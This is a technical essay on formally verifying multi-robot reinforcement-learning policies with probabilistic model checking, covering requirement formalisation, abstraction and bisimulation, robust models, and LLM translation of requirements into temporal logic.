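The chosen policy has a perfect score on S1 because the cameras never catch agent 1. The probability of losing at least one robot is not published, but it can be bounded using the individual capture probabilities, which are 0.297 for agent 2 and 0.176 for agent 3. It ranges from 0.297, if agent 3 is caught only in runs where agent 2 is caught too, to 0.297 + 0.176 = 0.473, if the two are never caught in the same run. If the captures are independent, it is 1 − 0.703 × 0.824 ≈ 0.42. All of these values are far above 0.15, so an operator who read S1 as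 a limit on losing any robot would badly underestimate the risk.

S1 also adds nothing to the other requirements. The cameras can't catch all three agents without catching agent 1, so any policy that keeps agent 1's capture probability below 0.15 meets S1.

El Mqirmi and colleagues have a requirement that covers the loss of any robot, but they classify it as a performance requirement. All agents must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, so the chance that one or more fail can be at most 0.2. They check this on a version of their model in which the agents cross at the poorly covered spots. When every crossing is in full view, agent 2's chance of failing is by itself above 0.2.

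This mistake is easy to make in ordinary language. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This may mean that each rover can stay safe whatever the others do, or that the rovers can stay safe by working together. If one rover can push another off a narrow path, they can all stay safe by cooperating, but none can guarantee its own safety.

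PCTL cannot express whose cooperation a guarantee depends on. In the plant model a single policy moves both robots, so every property assumes that both follow the plan. In PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, a property can specify which players must bring about a result. A formula that begins with <<1>> is true only if player 1 can ensure the result no matter what the others do. Such properties are useful when a robot has to stay safe even if its teammate breaks down.

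### When adding up risks is safe

The plant model adds the risks of separate trips, and Riley's thesis calls the sum an overall probability. It isn't one, though it can be a useful bound. In the guarded building, the camera between hall B and room B detects an agent with probability 0.15 in full view, 0.10 in partial view and 0.05 at the hidden spot. An agent that crosses once in each way has a total risk of 0.30. If the detections are independent, the probability of at least one is

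1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.273

The sum is the expected number of detections. It is never lower than the probability of at least one detection, because a run with two detections counts twice in the sum but only once in the probability. This holds whether or not the detections are independent, so the sum can safely replace the probability when the requirement is an upper limit on the probability of harm. However, using the sum may reject acceptable policies, and more often as the risks grow. For example, ten crossings in full view have a sum of 1.5, while the probability of detection is about 0.80.

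The sum is unsafe to use for a lower limit because it can overstate the probability. Suppose the three figures are instead the chances that a robot notices a leak on each of three passes, and the operator requires a probability of at least 0.28 that it notices the leak at all. The sum of 0.30 meets this requirement, but the true probability of 0.273 does not.

Even an upper limit requires each figure to be correct at the time it applies. The plant table gives a risk of 0.03 for a short visit to room 4. If radiation damage accumulates in a robot's electronics, its second visit may carry a risk of 0.06 and its third 0.12. The total for the three visits is then 0.21, not the 0.09 obtained by using the table's figure each time. Adding the risks is still valid, but the table's figure is for a robot's first visit.

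### What PRISM computes from the plant's properties

Requirements C2 and C3 became R≥0.35 [ F finished ] and R≤0.20 [ F finished ]. Neither formula names the reward structure whose total it limits. According to PRISM's manual, an R operator without a named reward structure uses the first one in the model file. If the formulas were entered as published, no policy could satisfy both, because the same total would have to be at least 0.35 and at most 0.20. Presumably Riley and colleagues named the structures in their own files and left the names out of the paper.

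With the names restored, the battery property still sets a minimum on the charge used. Every move in the published fragment uses at least 1.5 units, so a single move satisfies R≥0.35, and a policy that wastes charge satisfies it even more easily. The correction depends on the size of the battery. If the battery holds 100 units and 35 must remain, the property should cap the charge used at 65.

The target "finished" also makes the 0.80 in C1 irrelevant. PRISM treats the expected total up to a target as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the target. A policy that finishes the patrol with probability 0.80 satisfies C1, but its expected battery and risk totals are both infinite. For that policy, the battery property as published passes regardless of what the robots do, and the risk property fails even if they never go near room 4. Together, the three properties therefore require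 the patrol to finish with probability 1.

This did no harm in the published model, where every move succeeds, but it would matter in a more realistic one. If an engineer replaced the added-up risks with a 0.03 chance that each visit to room 4 disables a robot and ends the patrol, three visits would succeed with probability 0.97³ ≈ 0.91, which is above 0.80. But according to PRISM's FAQ, the minimum expected total in an MDP is finite only if the maximum probability of reaching the target is 1. Here that probability is 0.91, so the minimum is infinite and no policy can satisfy C3.

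Riley's thesis later uses a different form, C<=200, which adds up costs over the first 200 steps. The total is always finite, but the property no longer refers to finishing the patrol. One of the thesis's queries specifies only low battery use and low risk over those steps. If the layout lets the robots get stuck where every neighbouring room has already had its three visits, an abandoned patrol could score better on both than a completed one, so a separate property has to require completion.

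### Who bears the risk

Riley and colleagues write in their description of the plant that the radiation in room 4 can damage the robots unless they divide the three visits sensibly, and that the time a single robot spends there should be limited. The requirement they derive from this, C3, is to minimise time in room 4, with no mention of a single robot, and the formula limits the two robots' combined risk. Three visits via Hallway A carry a total risk of 0.09 whether the robots share them or robot 1 makes all three, so the formula gives the same result for the sensible division and the one the text warns about.

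Separate totals for each robot would restore the original meaning. The labels in the model already include the robot's number, so this takes little work. With the same 100-unit battery, and a limit on risk chosen for illustration, the properties might be:

```
P>=0.80 [ F finished ]
R{"energy1"}<=65 [ C<=200 ]
R{"energy2"}<=65 [ C<=200 ]
R{"risk1"}<=0.08 [ C<=200 ]
R{"risk2"}<=0.08 [ C<=200 ]
```

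A limit of 0.08 lets a robot visit room 4 at most twice, so the robots must share the work. The team's total risk is then at most 0.16, within the original limit of 0.20.

Separate totals are still averages. In the plant model this makes no difference, because a fixed policy always produces the same run. In a model with chance outcomes, two policies can have the same average losses but very different worst outcomes. Suppose one policy sends the robots into a dangerous room separately and loses exactly one of them in 20% of missions, while another sends them in together and loses both in 10% of missions. Under either policy, the average loss is 0.2 robots per mission and each robot has a 0.1 chance of being lost. After the first kind of accident, the remaining robot might finish the job or tow the other one out, but after the second, a person has to go in. A limit on the probability of losing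 the whole team distinguishes the two policies, so a property like S1 is still useful alongside limits on individual losses.

Severity within a single robot's run needs similar treatment. Riley's thesis assumes that every adverse event results in mission failure, so it treats a scratched sensor as being as severe as an injured worker. An engineer could give each robot a dose counter and require, say, P≤0.01 [ F dose1>50 ]. Unlike a reward total, a counter is part of the state, so 100 dose levels per robot would increase the plant's 147,456 possible states to about 1.5 billion. Averages are popular in these models partly because they avoid this increase.

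### Hazards nobody listed, and requirements that conflict

The errors so far concern hazards that someone had thought of. Hazards that come from interaction are harder to find. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* uses STPA because older methods look for components that fail, while many accidents now come from components that all work correctly but interact badly.

For example, the plant's reward for visiting a room grows while the room goes unvisited, so both robots have a reason to head for the same neglected room at once. If that is room 4, one robot may have to wait inside while the other clears the hallway, even though neither has malfunctioned. The figures in the table of risks are based on a clear way out, so they don't include the extra exposure from the wait.

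Adding a property wouldn't be enough to catch this, because the abstract model has no state in which two robots are in the same hallway for the property to refer to. A property about collisions, which Riley names as a typical subject for a safety requirement, would have the same problem. The analyst has to consider each pair of agents as well as each agent, which means one pair for two robots and 45 for ten.

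A longer list of requirements is also more likely to contain conflicts, and some conflicts make the list impossible to satisfy. For example, if total risk is limited to 0.08 but the three required visits to room 4 carry a total risk of at least 0.09, no policy can satisfy every requirement. Engineers can find the conflicting requirements by dropping one at a time and rerunning the model checker.

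Other conflicts arise only in certain situations. One rule may require a robot with a low battery to take the shortest way out, while another requires it to avoid room 4. These rules conflict if the shortest way out goes through room 4. PRISM can compute the consequences of each choice but not which matter more. The list of losses can help, because STPA links each hazard to the losses it may cause. If the battery runs out, a person has to enter the plant, while a short trip through room 4 puts only the robot at risk, so the battery rule should take priority.

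### Language models as translators

Few domain experts can write temporal logic, so having a language model write it is appealing. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real specification documents. The target language, linear temporal logic (LTL), has the operators F, G, X and U but no probabilities. Each model translated each requirement five times after seeing two worked examples, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 0.63 for GPT 5-mini to 0.83 for GPT 5.2.

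Results differed widely between requirements. The models translated two of the 15 correctly every time, including one that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard. They did worst, at 0.17, on a rule that allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer said that override is permitted if neither condition holds, but did not forbid it when one does, which was the point of the rule. For the plant, the same mistake would turn "no robot may enter room 4 during an alarm" into "if there is no alarm, robots may enter room 4".

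The second-worst result, 0.27, is more worrying for teams. The requirement was that the user who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Requirements for robot teams often have this form, where one robot may enter and the rest must wait.

An automatic syntax check would miss most of the errors. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true when the requirement was violated, but only two with incorrect syntax. Repeating the translation and checking whether the results agree isn't a reliable test either. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model and the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

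For team requirements, Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 1,100 sentences paired with formulas in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can guarantee. When a sentence had two readings, a model had to give both. GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt scored highest on the 218 test sentences, at 0.856, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their data scored 0.844.

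These figures depend heavily on which language model judges the formulas. The score of 0.856 comes from Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with human experts on 81.8% of the formulas they checked, more than any other judge. GPT-5.4 gave its own answers 0.634, mainly because it rejected harmless changes in the names of propositions. The experts usually sided with Llama, so the higher figure is more credible, but a developer could get very different error rates for the same formulas depending on the automatic judge used.

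Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the error rates may well have fallen. *LTLGuard* (2026) also reports substantial improvements for small models when the software restricts their output to valid grammar and supplies relevant examples. But a specification contains many requirements, and if each has a 0.83 probability of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that ten are all correct is about 0.16.

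Neither LTL nor alternating-time logic has probabilities or expected totals, so these studies don't measure how often mistakes like those in the plant's battery and risk properties occur. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) comes closer, with a tool that uses templates to turn a restricted form of English into probabilistic formulas in PRISM's syntax. To test the templates, the tool's developers generated random models, worked out the correct answer for each independently, and compared it with PRISM's result. This is good evidence that the templates produce formulas with the intended meaning, but the user still has to pick the right template and supply the limit.

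Before checking real policies, engineers could apply the idea to their own specifications by writing down a few policies that should fail. For the plant, one would waste charge on needless trips, and another would send robot 1 into room 4 for all three visits. Both would satisfy the published formulas. An expert can judge whether these policies should be accepted without being able to read PCTL.

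## Abstraction: when a small model can stand for the real environment

Premise 2 is that the abstract model is faithful to the real environment for the chosen properties, or errs on the safe side. This depends on which concrete situations the engineers merged and whether those situations behave alike.

### From positions to rooms

An abstraction function z maps each concrete state to an abstract state. For a robot in a building, z might map every position in room A to the state "in room A". The model does not distinguish between concrete states that share an abstract state, so it does not record where in room A the robot is.

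Actions need similar treatment, because one step north rarely takes a robot out of a room. An option is a sequence of actions that counts as one action in the model. El Mqirmi and colleagues define it by the states in which it can start, the policy that picks each action, and the states in which it ends. For example, "go from hall A to room A" can start anywhere in the hall, and it ends when the robot enters the room or a camera detects it.

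Agents take different amounts of time to finish their options. In the method of El Mqirmi and colleagues, agents that finish early wait until every agent is done, and the team then chooses its next joint option, which consists of one option per agent.

An abstract Markov game is a Markov game whose states are these groups and whose actions are options. Its transition probabilities are weighted averages. The probability that option o leads from group g to group g′ is

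P(g, o, g′) = sum over all s in g of w(s) × P(o, started in s, ends in g′)

where the weights w(s) within a group add up to 1. Riley uses the same definition in his thesis and ties the weight of a state to how often it occurs within its group.

The weights matter unless all the states merged into a group behave alike. At the door of room A in the guarded building, the camera catches an agent with probability 0.18 in full view, 0.12 in partial view and 0.06 at the poorly covered spot. If agents cross at the nearest spot and start near each one equally often, the average probability is 0.12. But a team that has learned to wait on the exposed side of the hall faces 0.18. The correct weights depend on a policy that the agents haven't learned yet, so nobody can know them when building the model.

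### The hand-built model

In the York method, an engineer decides what to merge and enters one figure for each move. Some of the figures for the plant are more cautious than others. Riley and colleagues base battery use on the longest route between two rooms, but they base the risks of room 4 on the average time a robot is expected to spend there. An average gives a fair estimate of risk over many patrols if the robots' journeys resemble those used to calculate it, but it isn't an upper bound.

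The model also leaves out travel time. This doesn't affect requirement C1, because a visit counts however long it takes, but it can affect C3, which concerns time spent in radiation. A model can therefore be faithful for one property and not for another, so engineers have to check each property separately.

Riley and colleagues give no test for whether an engineer has abstracted the problem appropriately. The support for premise 2 is the expert's judgement and any agreement later found in the simulator.

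### Bisimulation on a small example

The Imperial method replaces this judgement with a mathematical condition. A bisimulation is a relation between two models strict enough that both satisfy the same properties of a given class. El Mqirmi and colleagues use a *stutter* bisimulation, which ignores steps that change nothing the properties can refer to. They illustrate it with five concrete states and three abstract ones. A version with one robot and a guarded door might look like this:

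```
Concrete game                            Abstract game

v0 <--> v1 <--> v2 --0.9--> v3           s0 --0.9--> s1
                 |                        |
                 +----0.1--> v4           +----0.1--> s2

v0, v1, v2   in room A                   s0   in room A
v3           in room B                   s1   in room B
v4           caught                      s2   caught
```

The robot can also wait in any state. The relation puts v0, v1, v2 and s0 in one group, v3 and s1 in another, and v4 and s2 in a third. It is a stutter bisimulation because it meets these conditions:

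- Every concrete state has an abstract partner, and every abstract state has a concrete one.
- Partners have the same labels. A label is a basic fact, such as "in room A", that the formulas can mention.
- Whatever the robot can do in one state, it can match from the partner state with an option that reaches each group with the same probability.
- On the way, the matching option stays in its starting group until it enters its final group. This is called the branching condition.

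The abstract crossing from s0 leads to room B with probability 0.9 and to capture with probability 0.1. A robot in v0 can match it by walking to v2 and crossing there. In the other direction, waiting in s0 matches the step from v0 to v1, because both leave the robot in room A.

Now suppose the robot can also cross from v1, where the camera catches it with probability 0.2. No action in s0 has those odds, so the relation is no longer a bisimulation. The engineer can keep room A as one state, because a robot anywhere in the room can still walk to either crossing, but the abstract game needs a separate option for each crossing.

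### Finding the groups automatically

El Mqirmi and colleagues compute the groups by partition refinement. The algorithm starts by grouping states that have the same labels, which is the coarsest grouping that could work. Whenever one state in a group has an action that another state in the group can't match, the algorithm splits the group into the states that can match the action and the states that can't. It stops when no group needs splitting.

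For example, room A might have a pit, with v5 at the bottom. A robot walking from v0 to v1 falls in with probability 0.05 and can't get out. The only description that applies to v5 is "in room A", so the algorithm starts with v0, v1, v2 and v5 in one group.

1. From v2, the robot can cross with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It can match this from v1, but not from v5, and not from v0 either, because it may fall in on the way. The group splits into {v1, v2} and {v0, v5}.
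2. From v0, the robot can reach {v1, v2} with probability 0.95. From v5 it can't, so {v0, v5} splits into {v0} and {v5}.

The algorithm has found the pit without anyone labelling it as a hazard. But it needed the exact probability of falling, and it splits a group over any difference, however small. If the floor is slightly more slippery at each position than at the last, nearly every position may end up in its own group, leaving the abstract model hardly smaller than the original.

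### Which properties carry over

El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that two stutter-bisimilar games satisfy the same formulas of *weak* PCTL, which is PCTL without the "next" operator and without limits on the number of steps. Weak PCTL excludes both because stutter bisimulation ignores how many steps a robot takes inside a group. A response property such as "the robot is outside room 4 within five steps" is therefore not guaranteed to carry over from the abstract game to the simulator, where five abstract steps could take two hundred.

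The theorem compares whole games, and a game satisfies a property only if every joint policy does. A lemma used in the proof applies to a single abstract policy. It shows that for each joint policy in one game, the other game has a policy whose runs match with the same probabilities. So there are concrete policies that do what the abstract policy does. Premise 4 concerns whether the agents learn one of them.

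The published proof also includes expected totals, such as R≥7 [ F end ], but the theorem does not hold for them in general because none of the conditions constrains rewards. Two games can be bisimilar even if every move has a reward of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The result still holds in El Mqirmi and colleagues' experiment because they count flags and arrivals, which the labels record. It can fail for battery charge, because a robot that paces up and down in room A before crossing uses charge at every step, while in the abstract game it waits in s0 and uses none. To check the plant's battery requirement this way, an engineer would have to add a condition on rewards or make the charge level a label.

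### When the order of two moves matters

The branching condition is hard for teams to meet. Suppose a joint option has robot 1 leave room 4 while robot 2 enters it. Under the strict condition, the team must go directly from the starting group to the final one, so both robots must pass through their doorways in the same time step. This is possible in theory, because whichever robot is ready first can wait, but in practice a shield that enforced it would constantly interrupt the learners.

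El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore relax the condition during learning. Each agent's own labels may change once in the course of an option, and so may the labels the team shares, but these changes no longer have to happen together. This allows a state that the abstract game skips:

```
Abstract:  1 inside, 2 outside ------------------> 1 outside, 2 inside

Concrete:  1 inside, 2 outside --> both inside --> 1 outside, 2 inside
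```

Suppose the operator requires robot 2 to stay out of room 4 until robot 1 has left:

P≥1 [ ¬inside2 U ¬inside1 ]

The property holds in the abstract game, because robot 1 is already outside in the first state where robot 2 is inside, but it fails at the middle state of the concrete game. The relaxed theorem covers any weak PCTL formula about one agent's labels, any formula with a single label, and any formula whose only temporal operator is "eventually". It doesn't cover this formula, which uses "until" with labels of two different agents.

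That last class includes properties that can fail in the concrete environment once the team is held to one abstract policy. The requirement that the robots are never in room 4 together, P≤0 [ F (inside1 ∧ inside2) ], uses only "eventually", yet it holds along the abstract run above and fails along the concrete one. The proof compares the states in which options begin and end, so it misses a combination that occurs only in between. The team properties in El Mqirmi's experiment avoid this problem because capture and arrival are permanent. If all three agents are caught during an option, they are still caught when it ends.

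The York method has the same weakness for a different reason. Its PRISM model moves one robot at a time, so if a policy has robot 1 leave room 4 before robot 2 enters, the model checker will confirm that they never meet there. In the simulator, the robots move simultaneously and at their own pace. Unless something makes robot 2 wait, it could enter room 4 before robot 1 has left, despite the verified order.

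### What the expert still has to supply

The refinement algorithm takes the concrete Markov game as its input, including all its transition probabilities. That game has 820 million states, so with three agents and four actions each, the algorithm has about 52 billion combinations of state and joint action to compare. El Mqirmi and colleagues describe this game as too large to model-check and initially unknown to the agents.

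These statements are compatible if the engineers know things that the agents don't. El Mqirmi and colleagues write that for the guarded building it is enough to know the room layout and each camera's lowest and highest detection probability, and that an expert must define the labels. With these facts, an engineer could write the abstract game directly, with one option per doorway, without processing 820 million states.

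But the facts are enough only if nothing else in the building matters. The expert also has to confirm, at least implicitly, that an agent can reach every doorway from anywhere in a room, that walking around inside a room is harmless, and that one agent's position never blocks another. Each of these assumptions corresponds to a condition of the bisimulation, and the pit in room A would violate two of those conditions. The Imperial method is therefore closer to the York method than the word "automatic" suggests. Its advantage is that an engineer can use the conditions to work out exactly what to ask the expert.

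### A pessimistic model for safety, an optimistic one for success

El Mqirmi and colleagues check safety on a pessimistic abstract game, which assumes that agents always cross in full view of the cameras, and task success on an optimistic one, which assumes that they always cross at the poorly covered spot. The two sets of results therefore don't describe the same team behaviour. In the pessimistic game the cameras catch agent 2 with probability 0.297, so it reaches the goal with probability at most 0.703, below the required 0.80. The published 0.88 for agent 2 comes from the optimistic game. The combined claim is that the team is safe wherever it crosses, and that it succeeds often enough if it learns to cross well. That is reasonable for collecting flags, but when a robot is carrying oxygen to a trapped worker, failing to arrive is itself the harm, so the engineers would have to check arrival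 on the pessimistic game too.

Neither abstract game is bisimilar to the concrete game of the building, because the concrete game contains crossings in full, partial and poor view and each abstract game contains only one kind. The preservation theorem therefore doesn't apply to either of them as it stands. The safety result needs a different argument, that raising every detection probability can only raise the probability of capture. This is true for a single agent on a fixed route. If the camera at the next door catches the agent with probability q, and later cameras catch it with probability c when the first one misses, the total probability of capture is q + (1 − q)c, which grows with q.

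For a team it can be false, because what happens to one agent may change what another does. Suppose agent 3 enters room A first, and agent 2 then goes in and out only if agent 3 was not caught entering. Agent 2's limit is 0.3.

| How the agents cross | Agent 3 gets in | Agent 2 caught if it goes | Agent 2 caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in full view (pessimistic game) | 0.82 | 1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.328 | 0.269 |
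| Agent 3 at the poorly covered spot, agent 2 in full view | 0.94 | 0.328 | 0.308 |

This policy passes the check in the pessimistic game, even though agent 2 breaks its limit as soon as agent 3 learns to cross well. The published figures for El Mqirmi's experiment show this kind of dependence between agents. In the optimistic game, agent 1 always reaches the goal, agent 2 reaches it with probability 0.8835 and agent 3 with probability 0.9422. If these outcomes were independent, all three agents would reach the goal with probability 0.832, but the model checker computed 0.839. It is unknown whether the dependence raises agent 2's risk of being caught. That risk was computed as 0.297, so close to the limit that a small increase would break it, although the trained agents, which mostly learned to cross well, were caught far less often than that.

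### How small errors add up

Even a careful expert will get some probabilities slightly wrong. The usual measure of the error in one step is the total variation distance between the true and the modelled probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If a move always succeeds in the model, but in reality succeeds with probability 0.99 and damages the robot with probability 0.01, the distance is (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01.

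Suppose the distance is at most 0.01 at every step. One can then imagine the real run and the modelled run side by side, arranged so that they take the same transition with probability at least 0.99 each time. They agree for n steps with probability at least 0.99ⁿ. The probability of reaching a given state within n steps can therefore differ between model and reality by at most

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Riley's larger plant has eight places that need three visits each, so a patrol takes at least 24 moves. For n = 24, the bound is 1 − 0.786 ≈ 0.21. The shift can be this large. If every move carries a 0.01 chance of damage that the model leaves out, the model gives a damage probability of 0, while the true probability is 0.21, which is above Riley's limit of 0.10 for this plant.

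The same calculation can be reversed to find how much error per move a given margin allows. In Riley's experiments on this plant, the constrained robots' total risk was about 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.03. The risk is certain to stay within that margin over 24 moves only if the error per move is below 1 − 0.97^(1/24) ≈ 0.0013. Few experts could claim to know the behaviour of a damaged building that precisely. Many errors will be harmless or cancel out, but nobody can show this without knowing what the errors are.

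### Working with ranges instead of single numbers

When the expert can't give an exact probability, the model can use a range. An interval MDP sets a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. A robust MDP is more general and allows the true transition probabilities to be anything in a stated set. The model checker then computes the worst result over all allowed values.

Take the careful robot in the contaminated corridor, and suppose the expert can say only that on each attempt the chance of damage is between 0.01 and 0.03, the chance of staying is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the chance of success is between 0.42 and 0.54. A method called robust value iteration finds the worst case:

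1. Start with a damage probability of 1 in the damaged state and 0 everywhere else.
2. Rank the possible next states from worst to best: damaged, corridor, goal.
3. Give as much probability as the ranges allow to the worst, then to the next worst, and so on. Here that means 0.03, 0.55 and the remaining 0.42.
4. Update the corridor's value with these numbers and repeat until it settles.

The value goes from 0.03 to 0.03 + 0.55 × 0.03 ≈ 0.047, then to 0.056, and settles at 0.03 / 0.45 ≈ 0.067. This is above the limit of 0.05, so the limit isn't guaranteed with ranges, even though the answer with single numbers, 0.04, met it.

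The same method fixes the pessimistic game for teams, so the engineer no longer has to guess whether a high or low probability is pessimistic for each property. If the camera at room A catches an agent with a probability between 0.06 and 0.18, the computation uses 0.06 for agent 3 and 0.18 for agent 2, the worst combination for agent 2, and returns 0.308.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the maximum probability of failure within k steps in such a model is at least as high as the true one. They study a single agent whose trained neural network chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the agent's position. Each abstract state is a region of positions, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest probability with which the network picks a given action in that region. If a region contains one unsafe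 position, they count the whole region as unsafe. The proof needs no weights and doesn't require the merged states to behave alike.

However, the bound may be too high to be useful. If a region contains positions where the network almost always brakes and others where it almost never does, the range of braking probabilities is nearly 0 to 1. Bacci and Parker split regions until the ranges are narrow enough, which makes the model larger again. An engineer could do the same with a hand-built model by dividing room 4 into "near Hallway A" and "near Hallway D" when a single range for the room gives too high a risk.

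Bacci and Parker use ranges to account for differences between merged positions, but they assume that the effect of each action is known exactly. A plant operator usually faces uncertainty about both, so the ranges have to be wide enough to cover both.

### Learning the model from data

Where no expert knows the probabilities, engineers can estimate them from trial runs and use a confidence interval as the range. This takes a lot of data when the events are rare. To be 95% confident that a move has less than a 0.0013 chance of some unmodelled failure, a robot would have to make the move about 2,400 times without such a failure. Riley's model of the larger plant has 36 kinds of move per robot, so testing them all this way would take about 85,000 moves. That is practical in a simulator, but the estimates would then describe the simulator rather than the real plant. Running the tests in a real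 irradiated room would wear out the robots.

Recent research tries to measure the abstraction errors that matter. A bisimulation *metric* assigns two states a distance based on how much their rewards and transition probabilities differ, rather than only classifying them as alike or not. If a camera catches a robot with probability 0.060 in one position and 0.061 in another, the positions are not bisimilar, but their distance under the metric is small, and an engineer could merge them with a known loss of accuracy.

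Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, cites work in which agents learn an abstract model together with an estimate of its error. He says the main weakness of these estimates is that they tend to be conservative and often assume that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored every state. A learner breaks the first assumption when its policy changes. In his example, a delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never been there when a forklift was passing. The average error over all the training data would look small, since almost none of it came from the shortcut.

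Delgrange proposes making the error estimate local and updating it as data arrive, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data on it. He also proposes that the agent keep the set of all models consistent with its data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model. This approach, known as safe policy improvement, resembles a robust MDP, but its guarantee is relative to the old policy. If the old policy exceeds the plant's risk limit, a certified improvement may exceed it too.

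His paper sets out an agenda rather than an experiment. He acknowledges that safe policy improvement needs extensive data and doesn't yet scale to general environments. For a team like the one in the plant, hand-set ranges are more practical for now, and applying them to the existing PRISM models takes little extra work. Learned models become attractive when the environment changes during use and someone has to revise the figures.

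### What several agents do inside one abstract state

All these replies are harder to apply to a team, because the behaviour of a group of states may depend on where the other agents are.

Congestion is the clearest case in the plant. In the table of risks for room 4, each extra second inside adds 0.0025 to the risk. If a robot waits 15 seconds for its teammate to clear Hallway A, its risk rises from 0.03 to 0.0675. Three delayed visits have a total risk of 0.2025, just over the 0.20 limit. An engineer could allow for the delay by entering a range of 0.03 to 0.07 for this route. Another option is to add a state for an occupied hallway, so that the higher figure applies only when a teammate is there.

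The Imperial rule that all agents finish their options before any agent starts a new one would make this worse. Waiting adds no risk in the guarded building, because the cameras cover only the doorways. But in the plant, a robot that has just entered room 4 might have to wait there a minute for a teammate at the other end of the building, which would add 0.15 to its risk at the table's rate. For hazards that grow with time, each option would have to end somewhere safe. For example, "enter room 4, inspect it and leave" could be a single option.

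A bisimulation may miss the risk of collisions between robots that learn independently. For example, the abstract state "both robots in room 4" merges positions ten metres apart with positions ten centimetres apart. A bisimulation may allow this because, from either position, some joint option keeps the robots from touching. But that option coordinates both robots, and independent learners choose their actions separately. When they are ten centimetres apart, one wrong step by either robot is enough to cause a collision. To account for collisions, an engineer therefore needs to include the distance between the robots in the model, or add a separate low-level controller that keeps them apart and include its failure rate in the model.

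Communication can also differ within a group. Robots that move in common steps need a signal when the others have finished, and a thick wall may block that signal in one corner of a room. Even with independent learners, a joint abstract policy can depend on communication. For example, if the verified policy includes the rule "Robot 2 enters after robot 1 has left", robot 2 can follow it only if it can tell that robot 1 has left. If the signal is uncertain, the model should include a chance that the message doesn't arrive, and the policy should specify what robot 2 does in that case.

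Each of these additions makes the model larger, and the data needed to support it grow even faster. If a teammate's move can affect the outcome of a robot's move, the 36 kinds of move in Riley's larger plant become up to 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. At 2,400 trials per pair, testing would take about three million joint moves instead of 85,000 single ones. Engineers can avoid most of this extra testing by arranging the work so that the robots rarely affect each other, such as by letting only one robot at a time use Hallway A. The model can then treat the robots separately there, if something enforces the rule.

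## Verification and synthesis: what a model checker proves about a team

Premise 3 is that the chosen abstract policy provably meets the properties in the abstract model. Checking a given policy is routine, because the policy turns the model into a Markov chain and the model checker only has to solve a set of equations. Finding a policy that passes is harder, because even a small model can have more policies than a computer could ever list.

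### The best probability any policy can achieve

Value iteration computes the best achievable probability without listing policies. For example, a robot in a hall has to reach a control room. The direct route crosses a damaged floor and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the robot is lost for good. The robot can also go to a ramp and climb. A climb succeeds with probability 0.5, ends back in the hall with probability 0.45, and loses the robot with probability 0.05.

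The algorithm first gives the control room a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. It then sweeps through the states repeatedly. In each sweep, it calculates the value of every action by averaging the old values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The new value of a state is the value of its best action.

| Sweep | Hall: direct route | Hall: go to ramp | Value of hall | Value of ramp |
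|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.887 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

After k sweeps, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the control room within k moves. The direct route is better with only two moves left, but the ramp is better with three or more because the robot can slide back and still arrive in time.

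To extract a policy, the program picks an action with the best value in each state, which here means going to the ramp. If the robot can also wait in the hall, waiting also has a value of 0.909, because it leaves the robot where it was. But a robot that always waits never arrives, so the program must break the tie by choosing an action that makes progress.

No policy can exceed 0.909 in this model, so a requirement of 0.95 is provably impossible to meet. The same algorithm gives the lowest achievable probability of harm if it takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The engineer can use the lowest probability to check whether at least one policy is safe enough, and the highest to check whether all of them are.

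Value iteration approaches its answer from below and has to stop at some point. A simple rule is to stop when no value changes by more than 0.000001. Suppose a robot on standby breaks down with probability 0.0000005 at each step, is recalled with the same probability, and otherwise stays on standby. It eventually breaks down with probability 0.5. But the first sweep raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000005, so the program would stop there and report almost no risk. PRISM and Storm both have options that also compute an upper bound and stop only when the two bounds are close. These options aren't necessary for the York model, because every run ends after a limited number of moves and value iteration reaches the exact values.

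Junges and colleagues show that it is impractical for the program to return every safe policy, which would give the learners as much freedom as possible. Choices that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so a complete description has to list every minimal unsafe combination. They construct a family of models in which this list grows exponentially, and a model with 22 states has at least 184,756 such combinations. In practice, engineers therefore work with one policy, a few policies or an incomplete set.

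### Trading battery against risk

With two objectives, usually no single policy is best. Suppose a robot has to visit a pump room and return. The short route there uses 2 units of battery with a risk of 0.03, and the long route uses 4 units with a risk of 0.01. The short route back uses 3 units with a risk of 0.07, and the long route uses 7 units with a risk of 0.01.

| Way out | Way back | Battery used | Total risk |
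|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 5 | 0.10 |
| Long | Short | 7 | 0.08 |
| Short | Long | 9 | 0.04 |
| Long | Long | 11 | 0.02 |

These four policies form a Pareto set, because moving from any of them to another improves one total and worsens the other. No policy in the set would use a third way back that took 8 units with a risk of 0.05, because the long way uses fewer units and has a lower risk.

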